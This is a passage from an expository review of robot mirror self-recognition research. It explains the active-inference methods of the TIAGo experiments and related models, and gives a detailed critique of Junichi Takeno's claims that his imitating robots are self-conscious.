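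Lanillos and colleagues criticized the 2009 version for reducing action and perception to yes-or-no values and for needing the vision software to consistently separate the body from its surroundings. Gold and Scassellati had anticipated the first criticism. They chose yes-or-no values for simplicity, but their formulas would also work with full readings of joint angles and paths through space.

A recent robot uses much richer information of this sort, but a different method. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a neural network to match a humanoid's 29 joint angles and the direction it faced with the outlines of bodies seen by a camera in front of it. They gave the network no labels showing which outline was the robot's. It learned from the fact that the current joint angles should fit one of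 the outlines in the current frame and probably none in a frame from another moment. Given two outlines, it picked the robot's over a person's 99.69% of the time and, in simulation, over an identical robot's 99.50% of the time. Unlike Nico, it doesn't need to see the body move, because it compares postures one frame at a time.

Unlike Nico, the newer system cannot conclude that neither body is its own, because it always chooses the outline that fits better. The simulated test was also easier than a test with a twin that copied the robot's every posture, because Chen and colleagues paired the two robots' postures at random. They define the self as the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's internal state, and a copying twin would meet that definition equally well.

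## Prediction error as evidence of self: active inference in front of a mirror

Nico's software recorded when its motors were running but did not predict where the arm should appear. A robot that does predict this can compare the expected position of its hand with the position of whatever it sees moving, and treat the size of the mismatch as evidence of whether it is seeing itself. *Predictive learning*, an account of early cognitive development, explains that a system that has learned to predict its sensations can use prediction error to tell its own actions from other people's, because its own are highly predictable and other people's are less so.

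Psychologists call the human version of this idea the comparator model. According to Butz and colleagues, the brain predicts the effects of a movement it has started, and when what it then perceives matches the prediction, the person has a stronger impression of having caused those effects. Researchers disagree about whether a match is enough for a sense of agency, and *Forced Yet Free* (2026) holds that prediction error alone does not determine that sense.

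Lanillos and colleagues implemented the idea on a humanoid robot called TIAGo. They replaced the question "is that me?" with "did I generate those sensor values?", which a robot can answer without any record of what it looks like. They studied the bodily processes underlying self-recognition and left awareness aside. They expected that a robot could pass part of the mirror test without being self-conscious.

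*Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies* (Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng, 2016) describes two ways for a robot to pick out its own body, and TIAGo uses both. A robot can learn a forward model and measure the prediction error, or it can learn which sensations occur together in time and space.

### Predicting where the hand should appear

TIAGo has a wheeled base, a lifting torso, a movable head and an arm with seven joints. These experiments used only the arm and a single colour camera. The camera can also measure depth, but a mirror distorts those readings.

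The software first computes optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image is moving. It then records the centre of the largest moving blob and sorts the directions of movement in the image into a histogram with ten bins.

The contingency classifier, a neural network, takes the histogram and the joint velocities and returns the probability that the robot's current action caused the movement in the image. Lanillos and colleagues trained it on the visual effects of moving the hand left and right, before the robot had faced a mirror. This training carries over to a mirror in front of the robot because, from the robot's viewpoint, the reflection moves left when the hand moves left and right when it moves right.

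A second network, a mixture density network, learns where the hand should appear. It returns a probability distribution instead of a single answer. TIAGo's network takes the seven joint angles and returns four bell curves over positions in the image. The software selects the most probable curve and uses its mean as the predicted position and its variance as a measure of uncertainty.

This second network has no prior information about the mirror, so the robot's first wave produces a large prediction error. The error triggers a learning phase, in which the software collects pairs of joint angles and blob positions until it has 200 or 20 seconds have passed. It keeps only the pairs that the contingency classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts too few, the network learns nothing and the system classifies the reflection as "not self". It does the same if the network learns something but still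 predicts badly. Evidence for "self" builds up only if the predictions become accurate.

### One quantity for perception and action

Active inference treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the same quantity, free energy, which is an upper bound on how surprising the sensations are under the robot's model. With the simplifications that Lanillos and colleagues adopt, and leaving out terms that depend only on the variances, it comes down to a weighted sum of squared errors:

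F ≈ ½ (e_p² / Σ_p + e_v² / Σ_v + e_f² / Σ_μ)

Here μ is the robot's estimate of its joint angles, and the three errors are:

- e_p = s_p − μ, the measured joint angles minus the estimated ones
- e_v = s_v − g(μ), the position of the blob minus the position that the network predicts
- e_f = μ′ − f(μ, ρ), the estimated joint velocities minus those that would take the hand to its goal, ρ

Each Σ is a variance, so a noisy sense counts for less than a reliable one. The perception equation changes the estimate, and the action equation changes the commanded joint velocities, a:

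- Perception: dμ/dt = μ′ − ∂F/∂μ = μ′ + e_p / Σ_p + (∂g/∂μ)ᵀ e_v / Σ_v + (∂f/∂μ)ᵀ e_f / Σ_μ
- Action: da/dt = −∂F/∂a = −(∂s_p/∂a)ᵀ e_p / Σ_p − (∂s_v/∂a)ᵀ e_v / Σ_v

In the perception equation, μ′ carries the estimate forward at its current velocity. The e_p term pulls the estimate towards the joint readings. The e_v term pulls it towards whatever posture would put the hand where the camera detects the blob. In that term, the derivative ∂g/∂μ converts an error in the image into a correction to the joints. The last term pulls the estimate towards the goal.

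The action equation has no goal term, because the goal affects the arm only through the estimate. Suppose the goal moves to the left of the image. The perception equation shifts the estimate as if the arm were already on its way there. The joint readings now differ from the estimate, and the action equation removes the difference by moving the arm.

### Adding up the evidence

To decide whether it is looking at itself, the robot calculates how probable the blob's position was under its own forward model:

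L_i = −½ (e_vᵀ Σ_v⁻¹ e_v + ln det Σ_v + n ln 2π)

This is the logarithm of a bell curve in n dimensions, with n = 2 for a position in an image. The first term penalises error in proportion to its square, and the other two depend only on the spread of the curve. The robot adds each new score to a running total, together with the logarithm of the contingency classifier's probability:

L ← L + L_i + ln p(contingent)

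In an invented example, the predicted position has a standard deviation of 32 pixels in each direction. A blob 32 pixels from the prediction lowers the score by 0.5 compared with a perfect match, and a blob 128 pixels away lowers it by 8, which makes the observation about 3,000 times less probable. A contingency probability of 0.95 lowers the score by only 0.05, while a probability of 0.05 lowers it by 3, so a blob in the right place still scores lower if it moves in the wrong direction.

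The software then converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1 and smooths it:

- p_norm = (exp(L) − LOGMIN) / (LOGMAX − LOGMIN)
- p_self ← p_self + K (p_norm − p_self)

LOGMIN and LOGMAX are constants that set the ends of the scale, and K determines how quickly the result responds to new evidence. Lanillos and colleagues call p_self the probability of being self, but TIAGo's software only scores how well a single explanation fits, whereas Nico's divided the probability among three competing explanations. A p_self of 0.9 is therefore a position near the top of the scale, not a 90% probability that the robot is seeing itself rather than someone else.

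### A hundred runs at the mirror

Lanillos and colleagues placed TIAGo at ten random positions in front of a body-sized mirror and ran the experiment ten times at each. The robot waved its hand left and right, with each target lasting two seconds, and paused randomly for up to about three seconds between waves so that the movement had no regular rhythm. After about ten seconds of learning, the visual error dropped and p_self rose. The robot classified the reflection as itself in all 100 runs.

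If the runs were independent, 100 successes would suggest a true failure rate below about 3%. They were not fully independent, because ten runs at one position provide less evidence than runs at ten different positions. The arm was also visible in the mirror in every run.

In the same number of trials, TIAGo faced a similar robot that made the same movements with its own random delays. TIAGo never mistook the other robot for itself. It also rejected a person who tried to copy its movements, and Lanillos and colleagues report that any small delay or difference lowered p_self. They do not say how many trials the person took part in or how closely the person matched TIAGo's timing, so this result is weaker than the other two.

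TIAGo rejected the second robot largely because of the contingency classifier. Lanillos and colleagues explain that TIAGo could learn nothing in these trials because its actions did not cause what it saw, so the prediction errors remained large. But the classifier selected which examples the forward model could learn from, so the large errors were partly a result of its classifications and not independent support for them. They did not test the system without the classifier, which would have shown how well prediction error works alone.

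During the trials, the other agent's hand also sometimes caused TIAGo's arm to make movements that looked like imitation, which the researchers had not planned. This follows from the equations, because a hand in view creates a visual error that the robot can reduce by changing its estimate of its own posture, and the arm then follows that estimate.

The setup was simpler than an ordinary mirror scene. The software could follow only one moving blob, so TIAGo never had to choose between its reflection and a person standing next to it. It predicted only the position of its hand. Lanillos and colleagues say it could not pass the original mirror test, because it had not learned which places in the reflection correspond to touches on its body. It also had no model of its appearance, which a robot would need to notice a mark by prediction error. A perfect double could fool it, as with Nico, although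 the double would have to mirror the direction of each movement as well as its timing.

### An agency estimate for handwriting

TIAGo's smoothing rule follows an earlier simulation in *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction* (Kahl and Kopp, 2018), which modelled a system that writes digits and watches the result. Kahl and Kopp recorded one person writing each digit ten times on a tablet and trained a model with separate levels for whole digits, sequences of strokes, vision and motor control.

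As the model writes, it calculates a likelihood P, which is high when both the shape and the timing of the strokes match the intended sequence. It then updates an estimate of agency, â:

- K = F / (F + π)
- â ← â + K (P − â)

F is the free energy at the level of stroke sequences, and π is the precision, or confidence, of that level. Unlike TIAGo's K, which was constant, this K rises with F when predictions fail, giving the latest evidence more weight.

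When the model wrote a 9 and received correct feedback, the estimate quickly rose to a high value. When it wrote a 1 but saw a 3 being drawn, the estimate ended at about 0.2, above zero because the first strokes of the two digits partly matched. These results serve more as illustrations than as measurements, because the simulation is deterministic and Kahl and Kopp used an added signal to keep the model on the digit it was writing.

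Kahl and Kopp raise the objection that such an estimate may be little more than "a kind of tagging" of an action. They answer that it would do more within a larger model that also represents other people's intentions, but they left that model for later work. The objection also applies to TIAGo, because its program used p_self to decide when to stop testing but not to guide any further action.

### A simulated agent that avoids mirrors

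Children who pass the mark test at around two often look embarrassed or puzzled at the mirror, and adults whose appearance has changed after surgery sometimes avoid mirrors. Bauermeister and Lanillos (2022) simulated an agent to explore why people react in these ways in *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition*.

The agent chooses between looking at a mirror, a wall and a video of another person's face. It prefers to see itself looking happy or neutral, and it scores each plan by how closely the expected observations match its preferences and how ambiguous those observations would be. One level of the model estimates the agent's facial expression. A slower level estimates its mood and its valence, defined here as its confidence in its choice of actions. Bauermeister and Lanillos set by hand how strongly the belief about mood shapes the facial expression the agent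 expects, and they call a strong connection high meta-awareness.

The agent went through eight consecutive trials in each of two conditions, and in both it began sad and believed that it was sad. With low meta-awareness, it watched the video first and then tried the mirror. It saw itself frown, its valence fell, and it went back to the video. Its mood later improved, and it spent the remaining trials smiling at itself in the mirror. With high meta-awareness, it watched the video for longer and first tried the mirror in the fifth trial, when its valence fell in the same way. It then failed to notice that its mood had improved. The results show that this agent delayed using the mirror, although the paper's abstract describes it as avoiding the mirror "altogether".

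The simulation shows that a preference for seeing oneself happy, combined with a firm belief that one is sad, can keep an agent away from a mirror without any separate rule about mirrors. It also suggests that people who are most certain they look bad should be the slowest to notice an improvement, which researchers could test. But it cannot show that people avoid mirrors for this reason. The agent's mood improved because of a built-in rule tying mood to valence, with thresholds that Bauermeister and Lanillos acknowledge were arbitrary.

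The simulation also does not explain recognition. Looking in the mirror switches the agent's attention to its own expression, so the agent never has to work out whose face it is seeing. Bauermeister and Lanillos say that the model does not simulate self-awareness.

### Learning what to predict

A low prediction error can mislead, because some events are easy to predict whoever causes them. A robot could learn to predict a swinging pendulum very accurately without having any effect on it. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, deals with this by comparing two predictors that differ only in whether they know the system's latest action:

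agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

The gain would be about zero for a pendulum, no matter how small the errors were. Ye measured the gain in a small simulated network that received four wavelike signals and could alter one of them.

The network's predictions could compensate for its own actions even when it kept no readable record of having acted. Ye trained it to register whether it had acted within the previous 50 steps, but a simple readout of its internal state detected only 12.3% of these cases. Feeding a trace of its recent actions back into the network helped close this gap. Good prediction therefore does not automatically give a system a usable representation of "I did that". Lanillos and colleagues programmed such a representation, p_self, into TIAGo.

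Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, also compare acting with not acting, but without a forward model. Their simulated agent sends commands in random order, mixed with periods when it sends none, and measures how much each object changes in each case. It then shuffles the record of commands many times to see how often chance would produce as large a difference. For a robotic arm, the method identified 98% of the body's parts at the usual 5% significance level, but only 26% of the objects it labelled as body were part of the body. A stricter threshold raised the second figure to 65%.

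Learning a forward model also raises a circular problem. A robot has to know which of the things it sees to learn from, but it is supposed to find that out by prediction. TIAGo avoided this problem because its classifier could already recognize the robot's own movement. *Distinguishing Self, Other, and Autonomy From Visual Feedback* argues that infants probably separate self from other before they acquire forward models, and that simple correlation between visual movements could be enough to do this.

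The best recent results come from systems that follow this order. Chen and colleagues' humanoid picked out its own outline by matching postures, and they then used the chosen outlines to train a three-dimensional forward model of its body. The model's overlap with the robot's true shape was 0.902, where 1 is perfect. A model trained with every outline correctly labelled scored the same. The overlap fell to 0.867 when they deliberately mislabelled one outline in ten, and to 0.107 when they mislabelled half. The robot reached a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts using a model of its hand learned in the same way.

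Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction*, likewise trained a simulated humanoid to separate its body from its surroundings before learning to predict its movements. The robot lay on its back like a baby in a cot, moving its arms at random beneath a revolving mobile. One layer of the model learned which parts of the image varied with the joint readings. A second layer then learned to predict how the body would move and look, and it still labelled nearly 90% of pixels correctly 100 steps ahead. Without the joint readings, the model could no longer reliably separate the body from the mobile. The mobile was the only other thing in view and turned independently of the robot, so the robot never had to distinguish itself from another agent.

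## Takeno's imitating robot and the claim of machine self-consciousness

Junichi Takeno tested his robot with a mirror and with other robots of the same make, and he claimed far more from his results than the builders of Nico and TIAGo did from theirs. In *A Robot Succeeds in 100% Mirror Image Cognition*, Takeno (2008) reported complete success at "mirror image cognition", his term for the awareness that an image in a mirror is one's own. He also called the robot conscious. These claims rest on a few simple measurements, and the conclusion depends heavily on the premises he adds to them.

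In Wendland, Lahn and Vetter's *Roboter werden bald ein Bewusstsein besitzen* (2021), a German podcast interview, Takeno described where the idea came from. One dark evening in Freiburg, he saw another Asian family coming quickly towards his own, then realised it was his own family's reflection in the unlit shop windows. The silhouettes had no distinctive features. He concluded that movement was the key to recognising oneself, and that it might also explain how a two-year-old does so.

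### A robot that copies whatever it faces

Takeno used the Khepera II, a small commercial robot that detects its surroundings with infrared light. He programmed it to imitate whatever was in front of it by moving forward, stopping or backing up.

The program consists of modules called MoNADs, short for Module of Nerves for Advanced Dynamics and named with Leibniz's monads in mind. Each is a small recurrent neural network, so some of its outputs return as inputs. At every step, a MoNAD receives information from outside, along with a record of its behaviour and its interpretation of the situation from the step before. From these it calculates a new interpretation and a new behaviour. One loop carries information about the body and another the interpretation, and the two share a group of artificial neurons. In the podcast interview, Takeno compared these shared neurons to mirror neurons, brain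 cells that are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action.

The Khepera II had three of these modules:

- The imitation MoNAD interprets the other's behaviour and tells the motors to do the same.
- The distance MoNAD makes the robot back away when the other is too close and advance when it is too far away.
- The settlement MoNAD restrains the other two, using the information they send it.

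Takeno describes these as simple systems for reasoning, feelings and association. The "feelings" in this version amount to keeping a suitable distance.

Another program compares the robot's behaviour with the behaviour the robot detects in front of it, and lights a blue LED whenever the two match. The coincidence rate is the proportion of successful imitations. If this rate reaches a threshold, the program classifies whatever is in front of the robot as "self".

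### Consistency of cognition and behaviour

Takeno built this program around a definition of consciousness: "consistency of cognition and behavior is the origin of consciousness". Suzuki, Inaba and Takeno (2005), in *Conscious Robot That Distinguishes Between Self and Others and Implements Imitation Behavior*, claimed that a version of this definition explains almost all conscious human behaviour. Takeno (2006), in *The Self-Aware Robot*, took cognition to mean understanding. On this account, consciousness maintains consistency between information about how to behave and information about how to understand that behaviour.

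Takeno drew the definition from several sources. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as the subject lives it), observed that people can be aware that they are aware. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, another phenomenologist, held that consciousness is inseparable from the body's responses. Research on newborns who copy facial gestures suggested to Takeno that people come to know themselves and others through imitation, and he saw the discovery of mirror neurons as further support. He concluded that awareness of one's own behavior is an important part of consciousness, and that thinking and behaving are the same thing.

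This is why he made the robot imitate. To imitate, a creature must perceive a behaviour in someone else and immediately transfer it to itself. Staedter (2005), in *Robot Demonstrates Self Awareness*, reported that Takeno considered imitation the best evidence of consciousness.

Takeno also set conditions for a robot meant to explain human self-recognition. It should begin without complete information about itself, because nobody is born having seen their own face. It should cope with imperfect mirrors. Its program should account for known features of consciousness, such as awareness of others. It should also explain how a child who can't recognise her reflection becomes able to. The experiments do not address this last condition, because they compare how the same program behaves with different partners and do not follow a robot as it gains the ability.

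### Three partners and their coincidence rates

A robot's reflection always moves as the robot does, but another robot could also match its movements, by imitation or by chance. To rule out these possibilities, Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki (2005), in *Experiments and examination of mirror image cognition using a small robot*, proposed comparing the mirror with three other robots: one that imitates the first, one that the first controls and one that moves at random. Takeno's 2008 account covers the mirror and two of these robots, and dates the success of the experiments to 1 September 2004.

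In the mirror experiment, the robot imitated its own reflection. The mirror reflected 98% of infrared light, compared with about 85% for an ordinary household mirror. The coincidence rate was about 70%.

In the next experiment, Takeno replaced the mirror with a nearly identical robot. Cables carried commands from the first robot to the second, which had only a simple program for executing them. The first robot was therefore imitating a robot that was already executing its commands, and the rate was about 60%.

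Takeno then disconnected the cables and gave the second robot the same MoNAD program as the first. The two robots imitated each other, with a rate of about 50%. The three rates varied during the experiments but never crossed.

Takeno attributes this order to what he calls complexity. The reflection has exactly the robot's own body, so only imperfect reflection and stray infrared light disturb the match. With the cabled robot, friction with the floor and slight differences in motors and sensors disturb it further. The independent robot also has a more complicated program. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns how closely one machine's movements match another's and doesn't refer to a self.

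Lag alone could produce the same figures. In an invented example, a robot switches to a different action every ten time steps, and its partner copies each action perfectly but late. The two agree 70% of the time if the partner is three steps late, 60% if it is four steps late, and 50% if it is five steps late. A reflection has no lag of its own, but a cabled robot has to receive a command and start its motors, and an independent robot has to detect a movement before copying it.

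It is also hard to know how much agreement to expect by chance. Two robots that ignored each other would still agree half the time if each stood still for two-thirds of the time and divided the rest equally between moving forward and backing up. Takeno reports the same rate for the independent robot. The randomly moving partner from the 2005 plan could have supplied a baseline, but Takeno left it out of the 2008 comparison.

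None of Takeno's three experiments used a plain wall, which would have been another useful control. Infrared sensors on small robots usually send out light and measure how much returns. If the program judged its partner's movement from that reading alone, a white wall might have worked much as a mirror did, because the reading would rise as the robot advanced and fall as it backed away. Grey Walter's tortoises could dance in front of a white surface for a similar reason.

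### How 70% became 100%

A coincidence rate of 70% means that the robot's behaviour and the reflection's behaviour agreed about 70% of the time, not that the robot recognised itself in seven trials out of ten. Staedter nevertheless reported that the robot understood that the image was itself 70% of the time, and that Takeno aimed to reach 100% in the coming year.

Three years later, Takeno declared on the basis of the same experiments that he had reached 100%. The coincidence rate had not risen, but he now used "100%" for the program's verdict. The threshold was 60% and the reflection always scored higher than the cabled robot, so the program always classified the reflection as self. From this comparison, he concluded that the robot recognises its image as "closer to the self than part of the self".

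The distinction is legitimate because a classifier can reach the right answer every time from a noisy signal. But "100%" usually describes a success rate over a known number of attempts, and Takeno doesn't say how many trials were run in any of the three experiments.

### From the rates to self-consciousness

Takeno's argument has roughly this structure:

1. Consistency between cognition and behaviour gives rise to consciousness, and a robot built from MoNADs has this consistency.
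2. The cabled robot is part of the first robot's self, because the first robot controls it.
3. Anything that matches the robot's behaviour at least as well as a part of the self does is also self.
4. The reflection always matched better than the cabled robot.
5. Therefore the robot recognises its reflection as itself.
6. Self-recognition in a mirror indicates self-consciousness, so the robot is self-conscious.

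Takeno's claim about consistency states what gives rise to consciousness and leaves open what consciousness is, so it is a causal claim, although Takeno calls it a definition. It needs evidence from cases where researchers can tell by other means whether a system is conscious. Takeno's philosophical and psychological sources make it reasonable to connect consciousness with the body and with imitation, but they do not show that every system with the right kind of consistency is conscious. Few people would call a lift controller conscious, for example, although it sends the lift to the third floor, detects its arrival and keeps its record consistent with the lift's movement.

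Takeno could answer that the consistency has to come from two loops with shared neurons, as in a MoNAD, but he would then need to explain why that structure matters. He points out that the MoNAD can account for many features of human consciousness, but adds that this is natural, because he derived his definition from what people already knew about them. A theory built to fit a set of facts gets little support from fitting them. He also writes that he calls the robot conscious because it achieved mirror image cognition, but if meeting his definition were enough, the robot would have been conscious before it faced a mirror.

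Takeno stipulated that the cabled robot is part of the self. He defended this in Wendland and colleagues' podcast by asking whether the experiment involves two robots or only one. He argued that the controlled robot is a subordinate part of the other, as a hand or foot is part of a person. He granted that hands and feet have many sensors but thought it more important that the self controls them. However, control is a poor test of what belongs to a body, because people also control toy cars and televisions. The program only calculates how well two behaviours agree and does not represent the cable as a connection to a body part.

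Another weakness is that Takeno set the threshold using the same experiments he then judged with it. The reflection had already scored higher than the cabled robot, so setting the threshold at the cabled robot's rate guaranteed that the reflection would pass. Any threshold from just over 50% up to 70% would have separated the reflection from the independent robot equally well. A proper test would have fixed the threshold first and then tried new mirrors and new partners. Gold and Scassellati did something similar when they froze Nico's learned values before introducing the mirror. The 60% threshold also puts the cabled robot right at the boundary. Its rate varied, so it presumably fell below 60% at times, and the program would then have classified the cabled robot, supposedly a limb, as someone else.

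Even if the classification were reliable, a high coincidence rate would fall far short of self-awareness. The program's "self" verdict has no described further use, and the robot does not use the mirror to learn about its body or to find anything on it. Takeno's own descriptions are often weaker than his headline claim. In 2008 he called the mirror image a special "other" that produces a sense of being part of the robot's body. In a 2018 Meiji University article, *The world has started paying attention to robots with human consciousness*, he wrote that the robot judged its image to be "something special although it still recognized it as others". A robot that still classes its reflection as another has not recognised itself. In the podcast he described the robot's self as a symbol that a program generates. An engineer can inspect such a symbol, but its presence does not show that the robot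 has any experience of being a self.

Because the reflection scored higher than the cabled "limb", Takeno also proposed that people feel their mirror image to be part of their own body. He offered this as a physical basis for mirror box therapy, in which a reflected hand relieves pain in a missing one, and for the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's theory that infants form a self through their mirror image. These proposals assume that people judge their reflections by something like a coincidence rate. Takeno tested only robots, so his experiments cannot support that assumption.

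### A better robot would count as self

Takeno says his robot can't always tell itself apart from other robots. It will classify another robot as part of itself if the other's abilities, such as movement or sensing, exceed its own. He adds that no robot could outperform the reflection.

That is probably true, but it does not solve the problem, because a partner needs a coincidence rate of only 60% to count as self. Nico and TIAGo would also mistake a perfect double for themselves, but Takeno's robot would accept a much less exact match, as long as the other robot copied it quickly and accurately enough. Takeno's robot could also make the opposite mistake, because a dull or dirty mirror should lower the coincidence rate, and at some point the robot would stop classifying its own reflection as self.

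Takeno treats the concession as a discovery. He suggests that a person may accept an artificial limb as a real part of the self if it performs better than the original. A limb that responds promptly should feel more like one's own than a slow one, but a prosthetic limb is also attached to its user and moves at the user's command. The other robot in Takeno's example may be an independent machine that imitates well, and a program meant to separate self from other makes an error if it accepts that machine as part of itself.

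### What happened when the commands were delayed

In 2010, Komatsu and Takeno repeated the experiments in *Research and Development of Conscious Robot* with the e-puck, another small mobile robot with infrared sensors. They used six MoNADs. These handled imitation and association, and represented "pain" when the robot hit the mirror, "solitude" when it moved too far away and lost its image, and "pleasant" and "unpleasant" feelings based on those two states or on whether an imitation had succeeded. They also added a version of the cabled experiment in which they delayed the commands.

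| Partner | Khepera II (Takeno) | e-puck (Komatsu and Takeno) |
|---|---|---|
| Own reflection | about 70% | about 95% |
| Cabled robot | about 60% | about 76% |
| Cabled robot with delayed commands | not part of the comparison | about 36% |
| Independent robot with the same program | about 50% | about 49% |

The reflection again scored highest overall, which is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on one model of robot. The rise from 70% to 95% is harder to interpret because both the robot and the program had changed. For a time, the cabled robot scored higher than the reflection had, until the two robots' movements drifted apart. This conflicts with Takeno's earlier argument, which relied on the reflection always scoring higher.

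The delayed robot is a more serious problem for the argument. The first robot controlled it completely, so on Takeno's stipulation it was part of the self. Yet its movements matched the first robot's less well than the independent robot's did. If the controlled partner's rate sets the threshold, as it did in 2008, the threshold falls to 36% and the independent robot counts as self. If the threshold stays at 60%, a partner that obeys every command counts as other. Either way, one of the argument's premises fails. The simplest explanation is that the coincidence rate measures how closely two movements agree in time. Stoytchev's timing method similarly classified a delayed copy of the robot's own arm as "other".

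Komatsu and Takeno interpreted the falling rate as marking the point at which the robot had to start regarding its partner as another rather than as part of itself. They drew no firm conclusion and called for further study. The interpretation is not absurd, since people lose some of their feeling of control when the effects of their actions arrive late. But it implies that control by cable is not enough to make something part of the self, contrary to what the 2008 argument assumed.

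Takeno and his colleagues were less cautious about consciousness. They wrote that the successful mirror experiments led them to believe that their system could achieve self-consciousness and had the potential to generate conscious functions in all types of robot. They had tested it on two small mobile robots. They also said the added feelings allowed the robot to avoid disturbances "consciously", although it changed its behaviour only after meeting one.

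### "Engineering" and "conscious systems"

Takeno argues that his work differs in kind from that of others who have built robots for mirror tasks. In what he calls the engineering-based approach, a researcher achieves the desired performance without trying to explain human consciousness. He gives Nico as an example, along with the work of Pentti Haikonen, an engineer who doubts that passing a mirror test demonstrates self-awareness. Takeno compares such machines to a robot that recognises family members and their smiles without any of the human functions of cognition and consciousness. Such machines may be useful, but in his view they can't explain those functions.

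The alternative, which Takeno calls the conscious system approach, is to treat consciousness as a physical phenomenon, define it, turn the definition into a neural model and test the model in a robot. He thinks this approach could explain the principle of consciousness as a whole, while engineering produces only components. He compares preferring it to choosing Copernicus's astronomy over the older view that the Sun goes round the Earth.

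A model designed to explain a human ability should lead to predictions about people, while a program written only to pass a test need not. This is a difference in research aims, and it does not make one of the resulting robots conscious. Nico's software and Takeno's both classify something as self by measuring how well what the robot sees or senses matches its own activity. Takeno is certain that a set of ordinary recognition and control programs can also reproduce the functions of human cognition and consciousness, although he considers a robot capable of mirror image cognition very difficult to create.

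To show that MoNADs contribute anything special, Takeno would need to compare them with a simpler program. A few lines of code could record the robot's last command, estimate the partner's movement from the infrared reading and count how often the two agree. Takeno explains the three rates by reflection, friction, motors and sensors, so this program would probably put the partners in much the same order. If it did, the order would not be evidence for a conscious system.

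### The press report and Takeno's reply to readers

The robot became widely known through Staedter's article for Discovery News on 21 December 2005, which ran under a headline claiming that a robot had demonstrated self-awareness. In the text, she more cautiously called the robot a big step towards self-aware robots. She explained that red diodes lit when the robot performed behaviour it classified as its own, green ones lit when it detected behaviour by the other, and a blue one flashed when it did both at once by imitating. Thomas Bock of the Technical University of Munich praised the way Takeno had linked independent nodes at different levels, but this praise concerned the robot's architecture, not consciousness.

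Her article reports that the blue light flashed less often at the mirror than in other experiments. This conflicts with Takeno's 2008 paper, which says that the light marks each successful imitation and that the mirror produced the highest rate of them. The reporter may have misunderstood, but the discrepancy matters because Takeno's argument rests on this comparison.

Boing Boing's *selfaware robot* (2005) repeated the story the next day and described the robot's ability as "arguably a step toward self-awareness". By Takeno's count, more than 26,000 websites carried items about the robot within a couple of weeks, and people argued about it on forums. According to the Meiji University article, Takeno's research had previously been neglected and even condemned, and German and Japanese television programmes later covered it.

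Takeno replied to readers in August 2006 with his booklet, subtitled "A Response to Reactions to Discovery News". He addressed the complaint that consciousness is subjective and so has no scientific basis. Drawing on Husserl, he argued that a researcher begins with a subjective hypothesis, checks it against phenomena and revises it into one that more people can accept, until the subjective and the objective agree. He added that building the hypothesis into a robot makes it open to inspection, and is safer and easier than dissecting a human brain.

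This is a fair defence of the research. Scientists often start from a rough definition and improve it, and a working model can expose gaps in a theory. It is a weaker defence of the claim that the robot is conscious. Other people can inspect the robot's program and agree about what it calculates, but the original complaint was about whether any experience accompanies the calculation.

Takeno also expected that cars with the new kind of AI would drive on to a safe place and stop if their drivers lost consciousness, and that robots would interpret between languages, understand jokes and care for elderly people who live alone. In the same booklet, he said he aimed to build "a kind of mechanism similar to human consciousness", a more modest claim than the one he made two years later.

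### Later claims and outside assessments

Takeno's 2012 book *Creation of a Conscious Robot* restated the stronger claim at length. Its chapter *New Architecture of Robot Consciousness and the Robot Mind* introduces the machine as the first in the world to pass his mirror image cognition tests and describes this ability as the source of self-consciousness. The publisher printed admiring comments from several academics, but these are not independent replications of the experiments. One of the academics, Juergen Manner of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, later introduced Takeno to Wendland and supplied questions for the podcast.

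Takeno was still confident in 2021, when he told Wendland that his results "demonstrate an access to the core parts of human consciousness" and said the physicist Michio Kaku had described the experiment as the first of its kind. He gave the rates as about 75%, 60% and 50% and said he had used e-pucks. Those figures are much closer to the Khepera II results than to the 2010 e-puck results, so he seems to have combined the two studies.

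In a sympathetic review of the 2005 experiments, Conscious Robots accepted that the robots were in some way passing the mirror test, with 70% accuracy, but was reluctant to follow Takeno in calling them self-conscious. It preferred to credit them with "a-consciousness" of the image they recognised. A-consciousness, or access consciousness, is a philosophical term that refers to information a system can use in reasoning and in guiding its behaviour, whether or not any experience accompanies it. This description is more defensible, although Takeno's robot makes very limited use of the information.

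*Apophatic science* (2021) draws the opposite lesson from models of this general kind. If a programmer can build the core principles of a theory of consciousness into a computer model, the paper treats this as evidence that the theory is incomplete. On that view, Takeno's robot would be useful evidence against his own definition, because it would show that a machine can have the consistency he describes and still lack something essential. But this reasoning depends on the judgement that the machine isn't conscious, which Takeno would reject.

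In Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012), the roboticist Alan Winfield imagined a robot that compares its camera image with a stored picture of itself and lights an LED to signal "that's me!" He thought such a robot would be trivial to build, and concluded that anyone assessing a claim like this has to examine the robot's internal mechanism. Takeno's robot is more interesting than Winfield's because it works from movement and needs no stored picture. Winfield also proposed a minimal definition of self-awareness: a system qualifies if it monitors some internal property and responds appropriately when that property changes. A robot that switches on a warning light when its battery runs low meets this definition. Takeno's robot may well meet it too, since it tracks its own behaviour and lights an LED when that behaviour matches its partner's.

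## Using a mirror to locate things in space

People mostly use mirrors to find out where things are, but Takeno's robot did not use its reflection to locate anything. A driver can locate the car behind in the rear-view mirror without needing to recognize their own reflection. Similarly, a robot could locate a reflected cup without having a label for itself. Nico's 2007 software could label a reflected arm "self", but it did so without any information about the arm's position.

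### A virtual camera behind the glass

Hart and Scassellati (2012), in *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*, gave Nico a way to locate reflected objects. A flat mirror makes an object appear as far behind the glass as it really is in front. If n is a direction at right angles to the mirror (a vector of length 1) and d is the mirror's distance from the origin, a point p appears at

p′ = p − 2(n·p − d) n

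In an invented example, the robot's camera is at the origin and faces a mirror one metre ahead, so the mirror's unit normal is n = (0, 0, 1) and its distance from the camera is d = 1. The robot's hand is 0.2 metres to the right, 0.1 metres down and 0.4 metres ahead, at p = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). Here n·p − d = −0.6, so the formula p − 2(n·p − d)n places the reflection at (0.2, −0.1, 1.6). A robot that reached for that point would hit the glass. Applying the formula to the reflected point gives the hand's real position.

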